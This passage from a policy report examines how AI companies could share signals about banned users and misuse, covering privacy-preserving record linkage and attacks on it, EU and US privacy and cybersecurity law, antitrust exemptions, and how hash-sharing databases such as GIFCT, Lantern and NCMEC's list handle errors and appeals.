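Nearly identical records therefore stay fairly close, while moderately similar records look almost as different as random ones. But a few errors can make one person's records look unrelated. With t no higher than 10, linkage quality stayed above 90% of what ordinary Bloom filters achieved in all but one of the settings tested. Diffusion at this level cut the share of people identified by graph matching to about half.

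#### A new attack on diffusion

Armknecht and Schäfer broke this defence in 2026. Diffusion hides how similar two records are, but it does not fully hide relationships within larger groups, such as several people who share first names and surnames in different combinations. Their attack uses those relationships to build the graphs. The attack identified 905 of 1,000 people at settings the 2023 paper recommended, while ordinary graph matching identified two. The highest success rate at any setting was 91.6%.

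The test data made the attack much easier than it would usually be. Armknecht and Schäfer made the records from 40 first names, 25 surnames and two cities, which allow only 2,000 combinations, and half of these were in the database. They explain that the attack needs records related in this way and could not use the standard test databases. The result shows that diffusion has a serious flaw, but not that an attacker could identify 90% of the people in an ordinary customer database. The attack failed when the researchers used 20 hash functions instead of ten.

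A proposed replacement called SAUL gives each letter pair several random strings of bits. It combines the strings for all the pairs in a record by keeping the most common bit at each position. SAUL repeats this with different strings, usually four times, and combines the results. In its designers' tests, neither kind of graph matching did better than guessing.

SAUL also linked records more accurately than diffusion. The table shows F1 scores for the artificial customer records described above and for a set of fake identities in which every record contained an error. The version of diffusion in this comparison used 20 hash functions, which made it safe from the new attack.

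| Encoding | Customer records | Fake identities with errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary Bloom filter | 99.0% | About 99.99% |
| Diffusion | 96.4% | 97% |
| SAUL | 97.7% | About 99.99% |

SAUL needed about 14 seconds to encode 100,000 records, only slightly longer than diffusion took, so speed should not be an obstacle. The main uncertainty is its security. Armknecht and Schäfer tested SAUL against the known attacks but do not claim to have proved it secure. Diffusion also withstood the known attacks when it was new, and Armknecht helped to break it three years later.

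*Embedding based Encoding Scheme for Privacy Preserving Record Linkage* (2025) proposes another encoding, which protected people better than ordinary Bloom filters in every graph-matching test. It worked better on short details, such as names, than on long ones. Two-step hashing gave the best protection overall, even though it had done badly on names in Vidanage's tests. The safest choice may therefore depend as much on the data and the attacker's settings as on the encoding.

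Organisations could also use secure multi-party computation, which lets them calculate similarities together without revealing their records or handing over encoded lists. Its security can be proved mathematically, but it requires much more computing and communication, and the organisations have to take part throughout. In most real projects, the organisations prefer to encode their data once and leave the comparison to a third party.

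### How well the method fits AI accounts

Health researchers assume that patients and clerks try to give the right details but sometimes make mistakes. A banned user has good reason to give different details. If someone calls himself John Eliott on one AI service and Peter Novak on another, a Bloom filter cannot connect the accounts, because the names have almost nothing in common. Alibaba's disposable email addresses and the life-science platform operator's new identities would also prevent a match, just as they do with exact matching.

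The method could help companies recognize banned customers who have to give something close to their real details. For example, a company might require a customer's legal name and address before offering access to a restricted model. A customer banned elsewhere would not necessarily avoid a match by changing the spelling of their name or giving an old address. The method would add little for the DeepSeek accounts that shared payment methods, because exact matching already works on card numbers.

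Tolerating errors is riskier with usernames and email addresses than with names. The usernames "jsmith81" and "jsmith18" probably belong to different people. With a blank added at both ends, each has nine letter pairs, and they share six. Their Dice coefficient is 2 × 6 / 18, or 0.67, the same as for "smith" and "smyth". To tell a spelling mistake from a different person, a company would need other details, such as a birth date or home address, which a chatbot account may not include.

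The number of comparisons makes this worse. Checking 10,000 banned accounts against 100 million customers involves a trillion pairs. Even if only one pair in a billion matched by mistake, about 1,000 innocent customers would be flagged. If a banned account used a stolen identity, a near match could flag someone whose name resembles the victim's.

The privacy risks would also differ from those in health research. Graph matching works best when the encoded list and the attacker's list contain the same people. Researchers measure this overlap as twice the number of people on both lists, divided by the lists' combined length. If all 10,000 banned people were among a rival's 100 million customers, the overlap would be only about 0.02%, far below the nearly complete overlap in the successful tests. A rival that obtained both the filters and the key would be much more dangerous because it could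 encode its own customer list and look for matches, whether or not the scheme allowed it.

The real-world uses that Armknecht and Schäfer list are all in health or government, and none involves an AI company. The published descriptions of Lantern and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement do not mention Bloom-filter linkage either.

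## The law on sharing misuse signals

An AI company that wants to send a rival a list of hashed email addresses has to comply with data protection law, the laws on private communications and antitrust law. Hiding users' identities makes it easier to comply with the first two but does little to satisfy antitrust law, which concerns what competitors do together.

### When a hash is personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, but not to anonymous data. Pseudonymised data falls between the two. It does not identify anyone on its own, but someone with extra information, such as a secret key or a list of names, can link it to a person. A hashed email address is usually pseudonymised data.

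The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled on such data in September 2025, in EDPS v SRB. According to *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the case followed the 2017 failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors, and invited their comments. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, with a code in place of each commenter's name. Only the SRB could match the codes to the names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

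The court held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person", as quoted in A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*. If a recipient has no means it is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* points out that lacking the key is not enough, because the recipient must also have no other realistic way to identify the person.

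This did not excuse the SRB, which could identify every commenter. The court assessed the duty to inform people from the SRB's position when it collected the comments, so whether Deloitte could later identify the commenters did not matter. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data in the same way.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, had taken a stricter view in its January 2025 draft guidelines on pseudonymisation. Under the draft, pseudonymised data stays personal as long as anyone could link it to a person with extra information, even if another organisation holds that information. The court rejected this as a general rule. The draft's practical advice is still useful, particularly that an organisation should decide in advance who must be unable to identify people and then check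 that its safeguards prevent those people from doing so.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a test like the court's into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The Board and the EDPS opposed this change in February 2026. The proposal needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states to become law. The change would probably make little difference for hashed email addresses, because a rival AI company can often identify the person under either test.

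The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers about privacy. FTC staff stated in 2024 that hashing does not make data anonymous. The statement is not binding, but it reflects earlier FTC cases. In 2023 the agency accused BetterHelp, an online counselling service, of giving Facebook its users' hashed email addresses, knowing that Facebook could match them to accounts. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million. An AI company that told users it shared only "anonymous" hashes with other AI companies could face a similar accusation.

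#### One hashed address in three places

Suppose Company A bans Ana for fraud and sends a hash of her email address to Company B through a neutral operator. The table shows how the European court's test would probably apply to the two companies and the operator.

| Who has the hash | What they can do with it | Probable status in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, the sender | Look up Ana's account | Personal data |
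| Company B, with a plain hash | Hash its own customers' addresses and look for a match, or guess other addresses | Personal data if Ana is a customer, and probably even if she is not |
| The operator, with a plain hash | Guess addresses | Probably personal data |
| The operator, with a keyed hash but not the key | Compare hashes, but not test guesses | Possibly not personal data |

A plain hash gives little legal protection because guessing is enough to recover most hashed email addresses. A secret key helps the operator only if the operator has no realistic way to get it. According to Baker Botts' *CJEU clarifies requirements and definition of pseudonymisation*, a recipient that can ask for the key may share legal responsibility for the data with the sender. Organisations also have to review their safeguards periodically, since a code that nobody can reverse today may be reversible later.

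Private set intersection could put Company B in a similar position to the operator for addresses that do not match, but the matches would still be personal data. Company A needs a legal reason to share the address regardless of what the others can see.

### When a company may disclose a signal

#### Legal grounds under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, consent is a poor basis for sharing misuse signals because a fraudster could refuse or withdraw it. Companies would more likely rely on "legitimate interests", which requires a lawful purpose, data that is necessary for that purpose, and a check that the person's rights do not outweigh the purpose. The regulation's introductory text lists fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, but a company still has to pass the other two parts of the test.

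Company A would have a reasonable case for sharing the address of an account it has investigated and banned for fraud, but a much weaker one for uploading every customer's address in the hope of finding a match. Private matching could help Company A show that it disclosed no more than necessary.

Sharing the reason for the ban can create a further problem, because the GDPR allows organisations to process data about criminal offences only under official control or where EU or national law specifically permits it. If Company A labels Ana a fraudster, the label could count as data about an offence, even though no court has convicted her. Recording only that she created too many accounts is less likely to count as such data, but it gives Company B less information.

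The companies also have to tell people what they do with their data. After EDPS v SRB, Company A should tell users at sign-up who may receive their data, even if it plans to share only codes. Company B normally has to tell Ana within a month that it has received her data. It doesn't have to if telling her would seriously undermine the purpose of using the data, which might be the case during an investigation. If Company B is in the US, Company A also needs a legal basis for sending the data outside the EU.

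#### The EU rule on scanning for child abuse material

A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, protects the confidentiality of private messages. In 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exception that lets messaging and webmail services voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material. It later extended the exception to April 3, 2026, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it for another two years. After April 3, the exception covers a service that scans EU users' private messages only if a further extension is in force.

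The exception probably matters less for chatbots than for messaging services, because it concerns communication between people, and someone who uploads an image to a chatbot is not sending it to another person. It could matter more for an AI assistant built into a messaging app. In either case, the GDPR applies to what the company does with a match.

#### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the main US law on disclosing stored messages. It covers services that let the public send messages and some that store or process data for the public. Whether a chatbot belongs in either group is debatable and may depend on the product.

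Where the act applies, a service generally cannot disclose the contents of a user's messages to anyone unless an exception applies. It can give another company account records, such as a name, email address or IP address, but generally cannot give them to the government without a legal order or an exception. Under this law, Company A could therefore have more freedom to send a rival Ana's email address than to send the rival one of her prompts or to send the address to the police.

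The act defines contents as any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message, which could include more than the exact words. A court might decide that a prompt fingerprint contains information about the prompt's meaning. That argument is weaker for a cryptographic hash, although a recipient that already has the same text can still use the hash to learn what the user wrote.

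Companies may disclose contents with the user's consent, which some might try to obtain through their terms of service. They may also disclose contents when necessary to protect their own rights or property. That exception fits an attack on the company's systems, and perhaps distillation, better than a scam against strangers on a dating app. Another exception covers reports of child abuse material to NCMEC. In an emergency in which someone could die or be seriously injured, a company may disclose contents to the government, but not to another AI company.

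#### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) removes some of these obstacles for information about cyberattacks. The act, which is separate from the US cybersecurity agency also called CISA, lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and the government despite other laws, including the Stored Communications Act. Indicators can describe a security weakness, a way past a security control, or the signs of an attack. According to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, the act protects companies that follow its rules from certain lawsuits and limits how regulators can use the information they share.

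Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows at the time is not directly related to the threat. It may use software to do this. If a hacker sends phishing emails from one address to 500 people, the company can keep the hacker's address but would normally have to remove the recipients' names. Because the duty covers only what the company knows, it protects bystanders less than a rule requiring the company to search for every personal detail.

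The act fits some kinds of AI misuse better than others. A jailbreak could count as a way of getting past a security control, and the IP address of someone using stolen API keys is an ordinary sign of an attack. The fake dating profiles harmed people without attacking a computer system, so they probably fall outside the act. Distillation is harder to classify because the act excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms, but distillers who use fraudulent accounts and disguise their location may be doing more than that.

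Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, thinks the act's existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says Congress should still add terms for threats such as distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that the act does not cover the current risks from AI. An AI company that relied on the act to share signals about distillation would therefore take a legal risk, even if Daniel's reading is reasonable.

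The act is in force as of December 5, 2026, but only until December 11. Congress originally gave it a ten-year life and has since renewed it several times for short periods:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The act expired |
| November 12, 2025 | Congress revived it through January 30, 2026 |
| February 3, 2026 | After a gap of a few days, the president signed an extension to September 30, with protection backdated to the first expiry |
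| September 2026 | A temporary funding law moved the expiry date to December 11 |

*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* is the source for the backdating, and *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) is the source for the act's latest expiration date. On November 30, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that Congress had not yet passed another funding measure, the most likely way to extend the act again.

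A longer renewal has support in both parties. The House's version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year extension of the law, but the Senate's does not, as Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include limits on government pressure over online speech. Democrats won the Senate in November, so the committee will have a new chair in January.

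If the act expires, sharing does not automatically become illegal, but companies lose the act's protections and have to rely on other laws. Daniel said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. That would affect AI companies more than established members of his group, because AI companies are still building their sharing arrangements.

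### Whether competitors may cooperate

US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal without considering any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing how much the agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition.

Telling a rival about a phishing website creates little antitrust risk. Sharing how much a large customer uses a model or what it pays is riskier, because a rival could use this information to set prices or win the customer. An agreement to ban every account on a shared list could also look like a boycott. For instance, a company that resells access to several models might compete with the AI companies' own products, and it could sue if those companies all cut it off together after a mistaken report of misuse. A plaintiff that wins a private antitrust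 case can collect three times its losses.

In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids could lead to unsafe buildings. AI companies would therefore need to show that their cooperation does not unreasonably harm competition, and could not rely only on its value for safety.

#### The 2014 statement on cyber threats

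Cybersecurity companies once had similar worries about antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said they did not consider antitrust law "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that sharing technical details of attacks can make networks safer and is very different from sharing prices or business plans. CISA 2015 went further by including an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats.

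The 2014 statement gives AI companies some reassurance about exchanging technical signs of an attack. But it was written for cybersecurity, and agency policy does not prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law. In late 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which had been in place since 2000.

#### The case for an AI exemption

Supporters of a new exemption argue that legal uncertainty is preventing useful cooperation. Just Security's contributors report that company lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies. A company can ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a planned project, but a reply often takes months, and a distillation campaign could be over by then.

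The best evidence comes from the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement on information sharing includes antitrust safeguards. Meserole, its director, told Congress that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. He said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were reportedly already exchanging information to detect distillation in April, so these concerns have limited cooperation without preventing it entirely.

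Just Security's contributors work through the Law Reform Institute, which proposed legislation on this subject and advised the sponsors of a bill that would create an exemption. They know the proposal well but are not neutral on whether companies need it.

#### What the bill would protect

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information or help each other with certain AI security risks. These risks include AI help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, AI systems that people can no longer control, and serious threats from distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and members of both parties introduced it in the House.

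Alibaba's distillation of Claude could qualify if it posed a significant threat to national security. The fake dating profiles and most ordinary fraud would not. Companies could still share information about those cases, but only under existing law.

The bill would require companies to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. They would have to prove this in court. Recipients would need controls to limit other uses of the information. The definition of "exclusive purpose" allows an "insubstantial" part of the action to have another purpose, which could cause disputes over distillation, where AI companies also have profits to protect.

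The bill also says that its protection for sharing information does not permit boycotts. Company A could tell Company B about a suspicious account, and Company B could decide for itself what to do. An agreement that both companies would automatically ban the account would be harder to defend. It might qualify under a separate part of the bill that covers agreements to limit the use of AI, but the companies would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing, and the department would have to keep the notice confidential.

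Unlike CISA 2015, the bill would not override privacy laws or specifically require companies to remove unrelated personal information. An exchange could therefore be safe from an antitrust lawsuit and still violate the Stored Communications Act or the GDPR.

#### Objections to the exemption

Much of the opposition concerns another part of the bill, which would let companies agree to delay or limit AI development. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose rules for safety talks instead. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes requests for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration appears concerned that leading companies would use the exemption to protect themselves from competitors. This is a serious objection to an agreement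 that keeps products off the market, but it applies much less to sharing the IP address of a fraudulent account.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about companies coordinating to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harmed competition. The responses are good evidence of doubts about a broad exemption, but the Chamber did not ask separately about sharing misuse signals.

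Some people in the industry also doubt that companies need new legislation. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. These views are consistent with Meserole's account, since companies may avoid lawful cooperation when they are unsure what the law allows.

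Agency guidance would address the legal uncertainty about sharing misuse signals without allowing companies to coordinate product releases. It could explain which technical details companies may share and confirm that each company should make its own decisions about accounts. The strongest argument for legislation is that guidance would not stop private lawsuits. A law limited to sharing signals could stop them without allowing the coordination on releases that most worries critics.

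The bill's chances are uncertain. On September 15, Claims Journal reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. It also reported that no AI proposal was likely to pass before the end of the year. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. The exemption could still be left out of the final law.

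#### European competition law

A US exemption would not protect AI companies from European competition law, which also restricts agreements and exchanges of information between competitors. The closest precedent is the 2006 Asnef-Equifax case, in which the EU's highest court considered a register that lenders used to share information about borrowers who might not repay their loans. The court said such a register generally does not restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, lenders cannot see which other lender supplied the information, and all lenders can use it on fair terms.

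AI companies could meet the second condition by using an operator that hides which company reported an account. The first would be harder to meet, because only a few companies make the most advanced models. The third could be a problem for an exchange open only to the Frontier Model Forum's six members, since smaller developers face some of the same offenders but could not use the exchange.

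## Who controls shared databases and how errors are corrected

Privacy and competition laws limit what companies may share, but the organisations that run a shared database decide most of what matters to someone listed by mistake. They set the rules for who can add an entry, whether anyone else checks it, and how it is removed.

### Who may add an entry

| List | Who adds entries | What qualifies | Check before entry |
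|---|---|---|---|
| GIFCT's database | Member companies and GIFCT | Content in GIFCT's categories of terrorist and violent extremist material | Comparison with GIFCT's categories |
| Lantern | Participating technology companies | Signals about breaches of a company's rules against child sexual exploitation | Manual review by the company |
| NCMEC's reviewed list | NCMEC | Images and videos that meet the US federal definition of child pornography | Three reviews |
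| Take It Down | People who report images of themselves | Sexual images taken before the person turned 18 | None of the image itself, because NCMEC receives only a hash |
| IWF's list | IWF analysts | Images and videos that are illegal in the UK | Assessment by analysts |

NCMEC and the IWF apply legal definitions, while GIFCT's members apply categories that GIFCT wrote and has since expanded. At first, members could add only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list that covers al-Qaida and Islamic State. In 2019, the year a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, GIFCT began to accept footage that attackers make of their own violence. After a review in 2021, it also accepted attackers' manifestos, propaganda with a terrorist group's branding, and web addresses that lead to such material. GIFCT (2022) explained that experts had helped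 choose the manifestos and considered each author's motives.

Members now also label hashes by type of behaviour. According to GIFCT, about 92% of hashes had such a label at the end of 2025. Of these, 75.62%, or roughly 1.7 million, were labelled as glorifying terrorist acts, 16.02% as graphic violence, 6.29% as recruitment and instruction, and 2.07% as imminent, credible threats.

Anyone can check whether a group is on the UN list, but deciding whether a video glorifies an attack takes judgement, and the answer can depend on who posts it. A supporter, a journalist and a human rights investigator may all upload the same clip, and its hash will be the same each time. But the narrow list also had a serious fault, because it left out people like the Christchurch attacker, who belonged to no listed group. GIFCT presents the wider criteria partly as a way to address a bias towards Islamist extremism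 in counterterrorism.

The wider criteria also make the database less dependent on governments' lists. In an interview for *A View from the CT Foxhole*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, GIFCT's director, Naureen Chowdhury Fink, was asked about the 25 or more groups the Trump administration had designated as terrorist organisations over the previous year. She replied that content has to meet GIFCT's own criteria, whoever produced it.

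Lantern's scope is narrower, but its categories also require judgement. A signal must concern a breach of a company's rules against child sexual exploitation, and sharing it must be lawful, necessary, proportionate and consistent with the company's public terms and privacy policy. The Tech Coalition notes that some of the content and behaviour in Lantern's categories breaks companies' rules but is not illegal. One category covers abusive images that people share to condemn the abuse. Another covers the early stages of grooming, before anything explicitly sexual happens, when the signs may be excessive compliments or intrusive questions.

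The Tech Coalition requires a manual review before a company uploads a signal, but the review may not cover the material itself. In 2024, most web addresses in Lantern had only a general label for child abuse material. The Tech Coalition suggested that companies may have found the links in adverts or discussions and uploaded them without opening them. Companies have good reasons not to open such links, but an entry made this way records only a suspicion. Web addresses made up 58% of Lantern's signals in 2025.

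Take It Down protects victims' privacy by collecting hashes instead of images, so NCMEC cannot check whether an image is sexual or shows the person who reported it. The Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study* reports that the service received more than 166,000 hashes in 2024. A false entry can be discovered only when a company finds a match and looks at the image. If victims had to submit their images, NCMEC could check them, but many victims would probably not use the service.

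### Checking the entries

A GIFCT member can mark whether it agrees with a hash's labels and whether the content belongs in the database. At the end of 2025, only about 2% of hashes (roughly 48,000 of 2.4 million) had any such feedback, and nearly all of it was positive. This positive feedback is weak evidence of accuracy, because members choose which hashes to comment on and can judge a hash only if they have a copy of the content.

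In 2024, GIFCT asked researchers from START, a US centre for the study of terrorism, to lead a review of the database. The researchers held sessions with member companies and with experts from six government and civil society organisations. The review produced recommendations on transparency and accuracy, which GIFCT (2025) promised in February 2025 to implement that year. In its report for 2024, GIFCT (2025) also linked the review's findings to its efforts to remove barriers to giving feedback.

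It is hard to tell how much changed as a result. GIFCT launched Compass, an online portal with guides and briefings for members. Gilmour (2026) writes in *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts* that Compass builds partly on the review. Better guidance may help a company's reviewers, but it does not check the hashes. About 2% of hashes had feedback both before and after the promised changes, and GIFCT's account of its 2025 work on the database does not list the recommendations it carried out.

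#### The audit of NCMEC's list

NCMEC has much better evidence because it hired Concentrix, a company that moderates content for other businesses, to check every item on its reviewed list instead of a sample. Concentrix (2024) reported that nine moderators examined 325,885 videos and 213,037 images between October 16 and December 8, 2023. Each item received two independent reviews against the federal definition.

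The moderators identified 59 exceptions among the 538,922 items, about one in 9,000. They decided that 55 did not meet the definition, including five that were cartoons or anime. Two videos were damaged, and the moderators could not tell whether the person in two other items was a child or an adult. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

The moderators spent between 40% and 65% of their working time looking at material. If they worked 40-hour weeks, they averaged about four to six seconds per review, including videos. Some abuse is obvious at a glance, but most videos take longer than six seconds to watch. The moderators also knew that NCMEC had already classified everything they saw as abuse, which may have made them less likely to disagree. The true number of errors could therefore be higher than 59, although it would have to be many times higher to make the list unreliable.

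Concentrix donated the audit, worth $300,000, according to NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors* (2024). The audit covered NCMEC's own list, so its result does not apply to the hashes that companies contribute or to Take It Down. It also measured only whether the right images were on the list, not how often companies' software matches an innocent image to one of them.

Retired judges have led outside inspections of the IWF's work, which is possible because the IWF, like NCMEC, has staff who can view the material. GIFCT protects users' privacy by keeping only hashes in its central database, but this makes an audit like NCMEC's much harder. An auditor would have to ask each member for the original content, and members delete originals when their retention periods end. Some members then remove the hash too, but if it stays, it may be impossible to check.

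### Removal and appeals

Suppose Company A uploads Ana's email address to Lantern, and Company B then investigates her account and closes it. Ana can appeal to Company B, because Lantern requires participants to have an appeals process. If Company B decides it was wrong, it can restore her account and leave feedback on the signal, but only the company that uploaded the signal can delete it. Until Company A does so, other companies can still find Ana's address in Lantern.

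Ana may not know that this happened. Lantern's published rules do not require Company B to tell her that a shared signal led to the investigation, or which company supplied it. She could ask under data protection law, but only if she suspected that a signal had been shared. Without that information, she can dispute Company B's decision but not Company A's original claim. An active investigation can justify telling her later, but it is a weaker reason for never telling people whom a company has cleared.

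GIFCT also requires its members to handle users' appeals. Members may remove a hash after reviewing it, after another member disagrees with it, or when terrorists' use of the content changes. GIFCT describes removal as a decision for members and gives users no way to request it.

Companies removed 44,210 signals from Lantern in 2025, up from 21,504 in 2024. These figures combine signals that a company no longer thinks belong in Lantern with signals whose retention period has ended, so they do not show how many signals were wrong. After a removal, the Tech Coalition keeps only the date and the type of signal. This protects anyone wrongly listed, but nobody can later count the mistakes or find out which companies made them.

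The IWF lets people appeal its assessment of a web page, including people who think it has kept them from legal content. Its best-known reversal came in December 2008, after it added a Wikipedia article to its list of pages for internet providers to block. The article showed a 1976 rock album cover with a photo of a naked girl. The block also stopped many people in the UK from editing Wikipedia, so they noticed quickly, and the IWF reversed its decision after four days. A mistaken entry in Lantern is much harder to notice, because it affects one person at a time and that person sees only an ordinary account ban.

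### What companies may do with a match

Both programmes rely on human review, but Lantern requires it before any action, and applicants have to show that they have enough trained staff to do it. GIFCT does not dictate how members use hashes or enforce their own rules, so a member could remove matches automatically if its policies allowed it.

The Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, human rights groups and academics, discussed these databases in October 2025. Its *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) warns that such systems are often so automated that they leave little room for human review. Smaller companies have the most trouble because they have fewer people to examine what larger companies send them. A small AI company that joined a sharing scheme might be tempted to treat a large rival's signal as proof of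 misuse.

The consequences of a mistake also depend on who receives the signal. When Lantern began admitting banks and payment companies in 2024, the Tech Coalition gave them a separate database. Technology companies could add a signal to it only after confirming that the case involved money, for instance through a transaction. Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy that reviewed the arrangement, treated access to financial services as a human right on which other rights depend. Someone who wrongly loses a chatbot account can usually find another one, but losing a bank account can make it hard to pay rent.

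### Enforcing the rules on members

Every year, Lantern's participants have to train their staff, complete a survey on their legal compliance and assess how they protect the data. In 2024, 25 of 26 companies met these requirements. The other could not, even after the Tech Coalition tried to help, and had to leave the programme. In 2025, 30 of 31 companies passed, and the remaining one had joined too late to take part.

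The removal shows that the Tech Coalition is willing to enforce its rules. But it has not named the company or said which requirement the company failed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the problem was missing paperwork or misuse of people's data. The survey also relies on companies to describe their own conduct, so it might miss an employee who looked up a rival's customers out of curiosity. Lantern limits access to designated staff and began requiring two-factor authentication in 2024. Participants in the Global Network Initiative's discussion suggested also preventing bulk downloads and automatically flagging unusual behaviour.

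Before admitting a company, GIFCT checks that it prohibits terrorist activity, publishes transparency reports and has publicly committed to human rights, among other requirements. Members with access to the database must also follow a code of conduct. In 2025, three companies published their first transparency report while working with GIFCT on membership, and six made a public commitment to human rights.

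### Requests from governments

A database of suspected offenders is an obvious target for police and intelligence agencies. In 2024, the Tech Coalition adopted a policy requiring its staff to reject government requests for information in Lantern when possible, respond only when the law requires it, and disclose as little as they can. That year, three participating companies told the Tech Coalition they had received requests related to Lantern. It asked them for details, but it has not published which governments were involved or whether the companies handed anything over. Its 2025 report gives no figure for such requests.

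The policy covers the Tech Coalition's own staff. Participating companies also have access to the signals, and the Tech Coalition gives them guidance on writing their own policies. A government that expects the Tech Coalition to refuse could instead approach a participating company that has a weaker policy or is based in a country where that government has more power.

Governments can also influence what goes into a database. GIFCT's Independent Advisory Committee includes governments and international bodies. The US, the UK, Canada, the Netherlands, Australia and the EU have all had seats, according to CTC. The committee advises GIFCT but does not run it, and only GIFCT and its members can use the database.

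According to the Global Network Initiative, online platforms in the EU must give priority to reports of illegal content from approved organisations called trusted flaggers. One of them is Ireland's central bank, which can report suspected scams. If a platform accepted a mistaken report from a trusted flagger and added the content to a shared database, the error would spread to companies that had never received the report.

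### The "content cartel" objection

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek made the best-known criticism of these arrangements in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020). She argued that when large platforms jointly decide what to remove, they gain power over public debate without becoming more accountable for it. Smaller companies adopt the larger ones' decisions, so a mistake that once affected one website can affect many. Users also cannot escape a bad rule by switching to another service that follows it. Douek accepted that cooperation can be useful, and that the case for it is especially strong for child abuse material, where there is wide agreement on what should be removed.

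Both GIFCT and the Tech Coalition can reply that each company makes its own decision after a match. This is an important difference from a joint blacklist, but it only partly answers Douek, because the members still share a definition of what deserves attention, and a company with few reviewers may rarely disagree with it. Companies that review matches independently ought to reject some of them. Publishing the number of rejected matches would be a simple way to show this independence, but neither organisation does so.

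GIFCT has also grown from four founding companies to 39 members, but existing members have a say in who joins. CTC's interviewer reminded Fink that GIFCT had once turned down TikTok, a competitor of several members, for controversial reasons. Fink did not discuss that decision, but said TikTok had since worked with GIFCT's staff until it met all the criteria. Members' influence over admission would matter even more in an exchange run by competing AI companies.

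#### Secrecy and widening scope

Critics have also faulted GIFCT for keeping its internal discussions private. Fink replies that it publishes an annual transparency report and regularly consults outside experts, and she calls some "healthy tension" with critics useful. Her reply is most convincing on the database's general contents, because GIFCT publishes detailed figures for its labels, but it does not address errors, on which GIFCT publishes very little.

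The people who run these databases have reasons for some secrecy. BSR warned the Tech Coalition that publishing too much about Lantern could help offenders manipulate it, expose companies to lawsuits and attract government demands for data. It suggested making some information public and sharing the rest only with selected outsiders. But none of these risks seems to apply to a yearly count of mistaken matches, from which an offender would learn almost nothing about how to avoid detection.

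Civil society groups also worry that a database built for one purpose will gradually be used for others. The scope of GIFCT's database has already widened from a UN list to millions of labelled hashes, although the changes followed public consultation, and it may widen again. Gilmour reports that GIFCT has updated its information-sharing agreement to prepare for new kinds of sharing, and that a group of members' investigators wants to exchange signals other than hashes, with human rights safeguards. In 2026, GIFCT planned to study audio, shared web addresses and the routes users take between services. Tracking those routes could involve data about individuals.

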